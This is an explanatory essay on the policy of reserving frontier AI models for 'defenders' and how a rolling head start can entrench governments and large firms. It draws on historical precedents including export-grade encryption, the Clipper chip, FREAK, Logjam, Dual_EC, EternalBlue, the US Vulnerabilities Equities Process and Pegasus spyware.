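# Reserving the newest AI for "defenders": security, and the power it gives governments and large firms

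## How a temporary head start can become a permanent lead

An AI model that can find flaws in a program is as useful to attackers as it is to the people who maintain the program. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability and the change that removes it a patch. To keep attackers from using the newest AI capabilities first, governments and AI companies increasingly give early access to security agencies, large software firms and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids. These groups, usually called "defenders", get the capabilities before everyone else.

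The reserved models are frontier models, meaning models about as capable as the best in existence at a given time. Each one loses that status within months, so early access to it gives only a short head start. But if the same organisations also get early access to each model that replaces it, they stay ahead permanently, even though no single capability remains exclusive for long. They may use this standing advantage to repair systems that everybody relies on. They may also use it to entrench themselves, by keeping their lead and making themselves harder to challenge or replace.

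### Why a capability gets cheaper

Training a frontier model requires an enormous calculation on specialised chips, so only developers who can afford that calculation can build one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses a model's performance as p = A(H(i)), where i is the money a developer spends, H(i) is the number of operations that money buys on current hardware, and A is the function that turns operations into performance using current training methods. Chips and training methods improve, so the same i buys a higher p each year.

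The money needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys better performance, for the biggest spenders as well as everyone else.

The access effect has been large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a wider range of estimates, from 3 to 60. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. Better algorithms alone would cut that to $12.5 million in three years at a factor of 2 a year, or to less than $500,000 at a factor of 6.

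These rates may be too high for small training runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations may account for most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023, and both help more in larger training runs. If so, a hobbyist would see much less of the improvement than a company with a large data center.

The performance effect turns a series of head starts into a lead. Pilz and colleagues illustrate it with three developers: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, another with a moderate budget, and an individual. The big spender reaches "Capability X" first, the moderate spender later, and the individual last. By the time the individual has X, the big spender has moved well beyond it. Commercial pressure adds to this effect. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that a fixed level of capability is a poor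 basis for a lasting market advantage, so companies have to keep building better models or compete on other services.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) on this difference between the moving frontier and any fixed point behind it. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever systems are best at the moment, while one with a fixed-capability target covers any model with a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, however old the model is.

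Controls on frontier AI are manageable because few organisations can afford the largest computing clusters. Export controls might limit how many countries can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The hardware needed to run AI of a given capability is shrinking too. Epoch AI estimates, from data to August 2025, that models that run on a single gaming chip match the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier.

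Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reached much the same view a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controls on a fixed level of capability would apply to ever smaller actors, perhaps one day including individual citizens, while controls defined relative to the frontier may remain feasible.

An uncomfortable consequence of this reasoning is that restrictions on frontier models, the most practical kind, can also last. Falling costs gradually weaken a ban on a fixed capability, but they don't weaken a list of organisations that get each new model early, because the list then applies to the next model.

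Toner wants policy to make use of what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the limited time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which society can prepare. Her suggestions go well beyond using good AI against bad AI. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure and help them rework their security, pay for defensive tools built on the best models, and plan for recovery after a large attack. For biological threats, she mentions stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

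Toner sees two ways to lengthen the window. Companies can hold back open release for months or years, which delays widespread access to the capability. Researchers can also get better at forecasting which capabilities are coming, so preparation can start sooner. Even so, she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil.

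### Restriction or resilience

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", much as they do with nuclear and chemical materials. States would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. Companies would guard their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can run once they leak. Models would also have safeguards against misuse, and customers who had proved their identity and a legitimate need would get fuller access.

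They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic. They put biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in the second category. An engineered virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment. Infrastructure is hard to defend because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has overlooked. Even known flaws stay open for years, sometimes decades, because a plant cannot stop running or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business, a problem they call "patch lag".

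Toner reads this as a plan to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. That is partly fair, because the paper calls for an international agreement with a "definitive prohibition" on releasing the weights of models as good as an expert virologist, which has no obvious end date. But its FAQ also describes nonproliferation as "not a permanent defense" and says it gives policymakers time to build resilience and more durable protections. Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to Toner here than her title suggests. They still disagree about where most of the effort should go, and how much control a government should accept once the capability has become cheap.

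In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the most advanced AI is at most a few months ahead of what the public can get. If restriction delays public access by only months, the urgent task is to make society more resilient before the delay ends. A government that wants a longer delay will have to license model releases, restrict open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and perhaps control the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this expansion of state power to be permanent, because the same argument for restriction will apply to the powerful digital technologies that follow AI.

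Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence from history is good but limited. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and have been free to download throughout. Defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a while teenagers could take down major websites. The precedent also fits software whose maintainers can issue patches quickly. It is weak evidence about a water plant that cannot switch off its controllers, which is the case Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most. The two essays largely agree on who is at risk. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

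None of these writers objects to a head start itself. Toner wants one for defenders, Hendrycks and colleagues would give vetted customers fuller access, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could usefully give defenders more time. The harder problem arises when the same organizations get the head start each time.

### A rolling lag of six months

Suppose a government or an AI company keeps a list of approved firms. A new capability appears every six months, and the listed firms get each one six months before everyone else.

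| Month | Newest capability of listed firms | Newest capability of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | none of these |
| 6 | B | A |
| 12 | C | B |
| 18 | D | C |

The listed firms are one step ahead at every date in the table, even though the arrangement works as promised for each capability. A became public after six months, and so did B. If C(t) is the best available capability at time t and L is the lag, the gap between the listed firms and everyone else is C(t) − C(t − L). When capability grows at a steady rate r, the gap is r × L. It closes only if progress stops or somebody shortens the lag.

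Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lag amounts to about 7 points. That is close to the gap between two leading models, GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025 (155.07), and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 (162.48). A firm without early access would be working with something like GPT-5.2 Pro while its competitor with early access used something like Fable 5.

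Older models, which did not reason at length before answering, gained only 6 points a year, so a six-month head start was worth 3 points. When progress speeds up, the same delay gives those with early access more than twice the advantage.

The index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It predicts the model's score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. The paper fits this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which allows comparison between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

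Capability on this scale tracks fairly well with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human would need. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured in 2025, that length doubled about every five months, so a model six months ahead could complete tasks a little over twice as long. They acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted. Early access to such a model would help someone hunting for software flaws more than a 7-point lead suggests. Epoch AI's list *Our latest work* also records a change in its statistical method on November 4, 2026. The figure of 14 points predates that change, so the current index may give a slightly different rate.

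The lag would not stay at exactly six months. Pilz and colleagues write that it widens because leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and now keep their algorithmic advances to themselves. Theft and the public release of model weights narrow it, as would a ceiling on useful performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a six-month lead at that task is worth nothing today. Even at a ceiling, early leaders can keep their position if customers find it hard to switch or if profits let them undercut newcomers.

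Some people think a permanent lead is desirable because the best models can defend against anything weaker. Toner grants in a footnote that this can work to some extent, in some cases. Pilz and colleagues see promise in it for software, where an advanced model might find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They see much less for biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. The defensive argument for a permanent lead is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, though even there it assumes that the fixes reach the people who need them.

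### Whether the head start protects anyone else

Some organisations need far more time to patch than others. Suppose listed firms need three months to find and fix the flaws that a new capability can uncover, while everyone else needs nine because they have fewer staff and older systems. Suppose also that attackers get the capability on general release, at month 6.

The listed firms finish at month 3 with time to spare. The result for outsiders depends on what the listed firms send them and when. If a warning arrives at month w and repair takes p months, attackers have w + p − 6 months to get in, if that number is positive.

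| What outsiders receive | Repair complete | Months exposed | Exposure as new capabilities keep coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing before general release at month 6 | Month 15 | 9 | Continuous |
| A warning at month 3 | Month 12 | 6 | Continuous |
| A warning at month 0 | Month 9 | 3 | Half the time |
| A finished patch at month 3 that takes three months to install | Month 6 | 0 | None |

The last column matters most for a rolling lag. An outsider who gets no early warning is still repairing the flaws exposed by capability A when capability B becomes public at month 12. From month 6 onwards, that outsider is exposed every day and listed firms never are, so the early-access scheme has protected only its members.

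Even a warning on the first day does not fully solve this, because outsiders need nine months to do the work and have only six. Someone has to give them a finished patch or warn them three months before the capability exists. The forecasting that Toner recommends would help with that early warning. A window of months is too short for equipment that takes years to patch. That equipment needs the other measures that Bernardi and colleagues describe, such as spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

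A software company with early access has a commercial reason to patch its own products, which benefits its customers whether or not they have early access too. It has much less reason to look for flaws in a rival's product, or in the custom program that runs a small town's water supply. If it does look, it will know about any weaknesses it finds for some months before the owners do.

### What "defender" can mean

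The argument for giving defenders a head start is that people who repair a system should see its flaws before people who attack it. In this sense, a hospital's only IT technician is a defender, and so is a volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of companies use. But nobody can grant access directly by role, because defenders and attackers use the same skills and a person can quickly switch sides. Differential access, the policy of giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than everyone else, therefore relies on proxies for the role that are easier to check.

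One proxy for being a defender is the type of institution, such as a bank, software firm or security agency. This test is quick to apply, but it favours organisations that are already large. It also admits organisations that attack as well as defend, since a security agency may protect its own country's networks and break into other people's.

Access can also be reserved for verified individuals. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "know-your-customer" checks like those for buyers of hazardous biological materials, which would give access to a virologist who can show a legitimate need but not to an unvetted consumer. Such checks would establish a person's identity and stated purpose, but what the person does afterwards would have to be monitored. The checks would also exclude people who cannot safely identify themselves to a company or a government.

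Sometimes "defender" means a whole state or a group of allies. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave powerful models with "responsible states" and deny them to rogue ones. By this definition, a government's police and spies count as defenders because of which state they work for, even when they target one of its own citizens.

Reserving the newest AI for "defenders" becomes a problem when people use one meaning of the word to justify the policy and another to decide who gets access. For example, a hospital technician will probably not get early access, even though "defenders need this first" is a persuasive argument for including them.

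### Over whom a lead gives power

Commercial and foreign rivals face a persistent gap. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small relative advantage can bring outsized rewards in direct contests, such as trading or litigation, because only the difference between the two sides counts. A rival that is always 7 points behind may lose most of the time. But rivals can also build their own models, buy from another country or complain to a regulator.

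The same arrangement may both protect citizens and expose them. They are safer if their bank has patched its systems, but a government or large company can also search and combine their records with tools that citizens don't have. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if one state gained a monopoly on the most powerful AI, surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". That case is far more extreme than a six-month lag, but it shows why legal limits matter more to citizens than the exact length of the lag.

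Even a temporary head start can do lasting harm to dissidents and the journalists who speak to them. One unpatched flaw in a phone can expose a whole network of contacts. Making the flaw public six months later does little for someone who has already spent five months in prison. A standing advantage is worse because it provides a new flaw whenever the old one is patched.

### Six questions for any head start

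A policy's stated purpose says little about which of these effects will dominate. The answers to six more concrete questions say more.

1. **Who chose the defenders?** A company, a government department and a legislature answer to different people, and a company may be choosing among its own customers and competitors.
2. **Who was left out?** The omissions matter most when they include organisations that patch slowly, since the nine-month repairers in the example are the ones who most need the time.
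3. **What else could the holders do with the capability?** A model that finds flaws in a firm's own code will generally find them in other people's.
4. **How long did the lead last?** This has to cover both the time until one capability became widely available and whether the same holders were first again with the next.
5. **Did outsiders gain?** Evidence would be patches and warnings that reached them before attackers had the capability.
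6. **What check existed?** A court, an auditor, a published list or a fixed end date can each restrain the holders, provided that someone outside the group has the power to enforce it.

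## Weak export encryption and secret software flaws: a precedent from US intelligence

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. Americans and foreigners mostly use the same products, so a weakness that helps the agency read foreign messages also endangers Americans. From the 1990s on, the US government tried to avoid this conflict by reserving a technical advantage for itself. It first limited the encryption available to others, and later kept software flaws secret.

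### Export-grade encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many guesses an eavesdropper may need. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and a well-funded agency could try them all even in the 1990s. A 128-bit key has far too many possible values for any computer to try.

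In the early 1990s, US law barred companies from exporting most products with strong encryption. An exportable product had to use keys short enough to break by brute force, as Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) explains. In practice, the limit was 40 bits for the key that scrambles the data and 512 bits for RSA, a method that browsers and websites use to agree on that key. RSA needs longer keys because an attacker can break it by factoring a large number, which takes much less work than trying every possible key.

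*Don't Get FREAK'ed Out by Export Grade SSL/TLS Security* (Internet News, 2015) reports that the researchers who discovered the FREAK attack believed US agencies wanted to be sure they could decrypt all foreign encrypted communication. Such a plan could work only while nobody else had enough computers to break the encryption too. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

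In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for phone calls inside the United States. The chip encrypted each call with an 80-bit key, which was too long to guess, but the government kept a spare key to every chip. Two agencies each held half of the spare key. Every call began with a short block of data that contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's spare key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

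In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took around 65,000 attempts, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the design within a few years. The agencies holding the half-keys, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, both belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the key protected against one corrupt office but only weakly against an administration that wanted to abuse the system.

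The export limits lasted longer, until the administration lifted most of them in 1999. Online shops needed strong encryption for payments, and the internet let people distribute software beyond the US government's control. These pressures made the limits unworkable, according to McGuireWoods' *Encryption and the Consequences of Public Policy*.

### FREAK and Logjam

Software makers kept the weak export modes so that new programs could still communicate with old ones. Sixteen years later, researchers found two ways to force modern browsers to use them.

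FREAK, an attack disclosed in March 2015, works when the attacker controls part of the network between a browser and a website. The browser opens the connection by listing the encryption methods it supports. The attacker changes that message to request export-grade RSA, and a server that still supports it sends back a 512-bit key. A browser with the FREAK bug accepts the key even though it never requested export-grade RSA. The attacker then factors the key, which in 2015 took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same key until someone restarted them, so factoring it once exposed many connections.

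More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable to the FREAK attack, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The NSA's public website was among them.

Logjam, disclosed two months later, attacks Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on a key. Both sides use a large prime p and a base g. One side picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each can now compute g^(ab) mod p, which becomes the shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work out a from g^a mod p, which is extremely hard when p is large.

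Export rules had limited the prime p to 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) exploited this limit in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Most of the eavesdropper's work depends only on p, so they spent a week on calculations for one common prime. After that, they could break each connection that used it in about a minute. They report that 82% of vulnerable servers used a single 512-bit prime, which exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular sites with encrypted connections.

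These experiments proved that the attacks worked, but not that criminals had used them. Still, a restriction aimed at foreigners had left Americans with weaker connections long after it stopped being useful to the government. Nobody had been responsible for removing the weak modes when the policy ended.

### "Nobody but us"

Adrian and colleagues also estimated that a national government could break a 1024-bit prime, twice the export limit. Breaking the most common one would let it eavesdrop on 18% of the top million sites. They thought leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done so. If so, the agency had a lead that very few rivals could afford to match.

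Intelligence officials call this kind of lead "nobody but us", or NOBUS. An agency may leave a flaw unrepaired if it believes no rival can find or use it. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a flaw that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit.

A secret number can serve the same purpose as rare hardware. Dual_EC_DRBG was a standard method for generating the random numbers from which programs make keys. It used two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. Anyone who knew a particular number relating P to Q could predict its output from a short sample. The NSA had inserted this backdoor (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Outsiders could not feasibly calculate the number, so the backdoor seemed safe from rivals. But in 2015 the firewall maker Juniper Networks discovered unauthorised code in its products, and researchers found that someone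 had replaced Q with another point. Whoever did this could use the backdoor without learning the NSA's number.

Dual_EC made people more suspicious of the elliptic curves that the US standards agency, NIST, had published in 2000. Many websites use these equations for digital signatures and for agreeing on keys. The popular curve P-256 has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a prime, where b comes from hashing a 20-byte "seed". A hash scrambles its input, so nobody can choose a convenient b and then find a seed that produces it. But someone who secretly knew how to break one curve in a trillion could try about a trillion seeds and publish one that worked.

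The NSA supplied the seeds for the curves without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The best available account was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise and later forgot the wording. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found the real source. In 1997 and 1998, the NSA had put the current time into an ordinary random number generator and tried its output, 20 bytes at a time, until it got a valid curve. P-256 came from the 1,842nd attempt using a starting time of 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

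In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) describes reproducing the result with a separate program and explains why it makes a backdoor so implausible. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, so even if the NSA could have picked any second in that period and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about 2^30 options. A technique that two cryptographers had proposed for hiding a weakness needed about 2^70, a trillion times as many. Valsorda still cannot explain why roughly half the valid seeds went unpublished, but the estimate of 2^30 allows for that.

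Most specialists already trusted the curves. But because the agency said nothing for 26 years, everyone else had no good way to tell a trustworthy standard from one like Dual_EC.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let the agency run commands on a remote computer without a password and without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

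A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and began publishing them in August 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14. On May 12, attackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked files, demanded payment, and used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers.

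WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts, which cancelled more than 19,000 appointments by NHS England's estimate. Most of the infected health service machines ran a version of Windows for which the patch was already available. In June, the NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue and did billions of dollars of damage.

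The NSA had used the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited for over five years before Microsoft patched it, and hospitals then had 59 days to install the patch before the attack. If the NSA had warned Microsoft earlier, hospitals would have had years to install it.

Even if others are unlikely to rediscover a flaw, a tool that exploits it can leak, as EternalBlue did. Using a secret tool can also expose it, because the target may record the attack and copy the tool. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used variants of some NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack.

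### Who decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government already had a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). After the leak, critics wanted to know how it worked (Dark Reading, 2017), and the White House published its charter in November 2017. The stated priority in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government [Charter]* is to serve the public's interest in cybersecurity by disclosing flaws.

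An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a review board. Ten departments and agencies have seats, including the CIA, the Defense Department (which contains the NSA), the Justice Department (which contains the FBI), Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the Treasury. The NSA also runs the secretariat. Software companies, hospitals and foreign governments are not represented. If the board can't agree, it votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

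The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely rivals are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether another method would work. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the manufacturer within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

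Agreements with private or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the review process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

The charter requires an annual report with an unclassified summary. The first public figures cover 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had kept secret after earlier reviews. Those disclosures benefited outsiders, but the report omitted how many flaws the government still held, so the public can't calculate the share it discloses.

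Andi Wilson of the think tank New America welcomed the charter but cautioned in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), "This is policy not law." A president can rewrite it at any time. A Senate bill introduced that May would have written the process into law, but Congress did not pass it. The people weighing the public's interest all work for the same president, and no court reviews their decisions.

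### How often others find the same flaw

The NOBUS doctrine depends heavily on the chance that someone else will independently find a flaw. Two teams published estimates of this in 2017.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) dating from 2002 to 2016. It found that after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years.

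*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws reported in widely used open-source software. It counted a rediscovery whenever two independent parties reported the same flaw.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
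| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The two studies differ even more over shorter periods. Ablon and Bogart put the risk below 1% in the first 90 days, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android within three months.

The studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's flaws came from a group that built working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart think those flaws resemble the ones a capable government would hold. Herr and colleagues took theirs from reports to software makers, which include many flaws that an intelligence agency might not want. Many researchers were searching the same code at once, often for rewards and sometimes with similar tools. Herr and colleagues also counted cases in which Google's automatic testing system and an outsider found the same flaw.

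They also had to correct their own data, because an earlier version had counted repeated reports from the same person or system as independent discoveries. The correction lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. They removed a thought experiment that applied their rates to the NSA's stock of flaws, because no public evidence established how similar those flaws were to the ones they had studied.

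RAND's figure is probably the better guide to what an agency holds, but it depends on a small collection that other researchers cannot inspect. It also measures how often flaws become public, while Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry more about a rival intelligence service finding a flaw and keeping it secret. Neither study could count those cases. Herr and colleagues also missed some public cases, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out.

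Even a low yearly rate of rediscovery adds up when an agency keeps a flaw for years. If the yearly rate is r, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Over five years, RAND's 5.7% becomes 25%, Chrome's 10.8% becomes 44%, and Android's 21.9% becomes 71%. These figures are rough because others probably find the easiest flaws first, which would lower the rate in later years. At a constant 5.7% a year, others would find 56% of flaws in 14 years, but RAND's figure for its longest interval was 40%, according to CyberScoop. Part of that difference may arise because some exploits were less than 14 years old, so others had less time to find them.

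### The case for keeping some flaws

Even critics such as Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, accept that a modern intelligence agency must keep access to some secret software flaws to reach its targets' phones and computers. Breaking into one suspect's phone under a warrant also leaves everyone else's encryption intact, unlike the export rules or Clipper.

In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for sharing images of child abuse, and used a secret exploit to identify visitors who were hiding their internet addresses. By 2017 it had reported at least 350 arrests in the United States and 55 American children identified or rescued. But it had hacked more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries under a single warrant. Prosecutors later dropped one case because they would not show the exploit to the defence.

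Agencies can also argue that disclosing flaws does little to disarm rivals. If others find only 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, disclosing 100 flaws removes about six that somebody else would have found in that time. The government also loses the other 94, while rivals keep any other flaws they have. Ablon and Bogart therefore suggest that stockpiling may benefit those who focus on attack.

This is a strong argument for keeping a flaw secret when it affects few people and gives access to an important target. It is much weaker for EternalBlue, which affected Windows computers worldwide. A single leak ensured that rivals had access to it, and hospitals that had never heard of the flaw suffered much of the harm.

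### What AI does to the rediscovery rate

Both studies use data from before AI models could search large programs for flaws by themselves. In 2026 an organisation can run many copies of such a model, and two organisations using the same model are likely to find some of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues had already noted that attackers, too, are more likely to get a search tool that is widely available.

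Suppose that the release of a new model lets outsiders find a share s of an agency's stockpiled flaws within a year, while the remaining flaws keep the old yearly rediscovery rate r. The new rate is s + (1 − s)r. If outsiders find a fifth of the stockpile, RAND's 5.7% rises to about 25%. If they find half, it rises to 53%. The share will depend on how hard the flaws are to find and how many people look for them. Defenders' searches also raise the rate, but the flaws they find first get patched.

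The elliptic-curve seeds are a small example of this. People had wondered about them for a quarter of a century, and Claude found the answer in less than half an hour. That was a historical puzzle, so it is weak evidence about the value of s for software, but it is a reason to doubt that a secret is safe merely because nobody has worked it out for decades. AI companies now have to make similar judgements, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they withheld cryptographic findings in December 2026.

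Until a model becomes public, an agency with early access to it faces less risk that others will find the same software flaws. By the time the model is released, the agency may already have the next one.

The VEP's yearly review is too slow if models become public within months. If an agency uses a model to find a software flaw, the board keeps the flaw secret, and the model becomes public six months later, attackers could have the model for about six months before the board reviews the decision again.

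## Spyware sold only to governments, and its use against journalists and dissidents

Most governments can't build their own hacking tools as the NSA can, so they buy spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone and copies what is on it. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells Pegasus only to government intelligence and law enforcement agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Spyware is therefore an earlier example of sellers reserving a digital capability for approved users on security grounds.

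Encryption protects a message between two phones, but each phone has to unscramble it for its owner to read, and Pegasus copies it at that point. The operator can also read old messages, photos and contacts, follow the phone's location, and switch on its camera and microphone. Some versions are "zero-click", meaning they install themselves without the owner doing anything. Pegasus infected the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish politician, while he was running an election campaign against the governing party. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years of his life.

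### Who may buy it

Before each sale of Pegasus, NSO reviews the buyer's human rights record and writes limits on use into the contract. Israel's Defence Ministry must then license the export, as it does for weapons. The ministry approves the agency that will hold the spyware, but the agency chooses which phones to target.

Israel has its own interests in these decisions. In 2022 the *New York Times Magazine* reported that Mexico and Panama had moved closer to Israel in important United Nations votes after gaining access to Pegasus. The timing suggests that Israel considered more than a customer's human rights record, though it does not prove a bargain.

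Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company whose founders include former prime minister Ehud Barak, promised to be more selective about its customers. In 2021 a Paragon executive said the company would never sell to authoritarian governments, according to *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that examines phones for spyware. Paragon's product, Graphite, reportedly reads a phone's messaging apps without taking over the whole device.

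### A leaked list and 67 phones

In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation that began with a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. The reporters believed NSO's customers had entered the numbers of people who were of interest to them. NSO denied that the list showed Pegasus targets and said the numbers might have come from a service that checks whether a phone is connected to a network.

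Some phones whose numbers are on the list may never have been attacked, so Amnesty International's Security Lab tested 67 of them. It found signs of infection on 23 and of attempted infection on another 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

That is 55% of the phones tested, but it is not a reliable estimate for the whole list, because the 67 were not a random sample. They belonged to people whom reporters could identify and who agreed to have their phones tested. The timing of the Pegasus traces is better evidence that the list was connected to NSO's customers. On some phones, the traces began within seconds of the time recorded beside the number, which is hard to explain otherwise.

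Forensic tests have limits too. Researchers search a phone's logs for traces already linked to a particular product. Citizen Lab tied one set of servers to Paragon partly because some displayed a page titled "Paragon" and a related security certificate carried the name "Graphite". A phone that contacted such a server was probably a target. But Android phones keep incomplete logs and overwrite them, so a negative result does not prove that a phone was never infected. A positive result usually identifies the product but not the customer.

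### What the courts found

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 after finding that NSO had used WhatsApp to target about 1,400 people with Pegasus. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, in California, ruled that NSO had broken federal and state computer crime laws.

NSO had long said that its customers operated Pegasus. Testimony unsealed during the case described a much smaller role, in which a customer entered a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO also disclosed that it had cut off ten government customers for misuse. This is probably the best evidence that vetting failed, because by NSO's own standards at least ten agencies abused the product after passing its checks.

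The California court did not have to decide whether any particular target was legitimate, but a London court found in 2021 that agents of Dubai's ruler had used Pegasus against his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during the former couple's dispute over their children.

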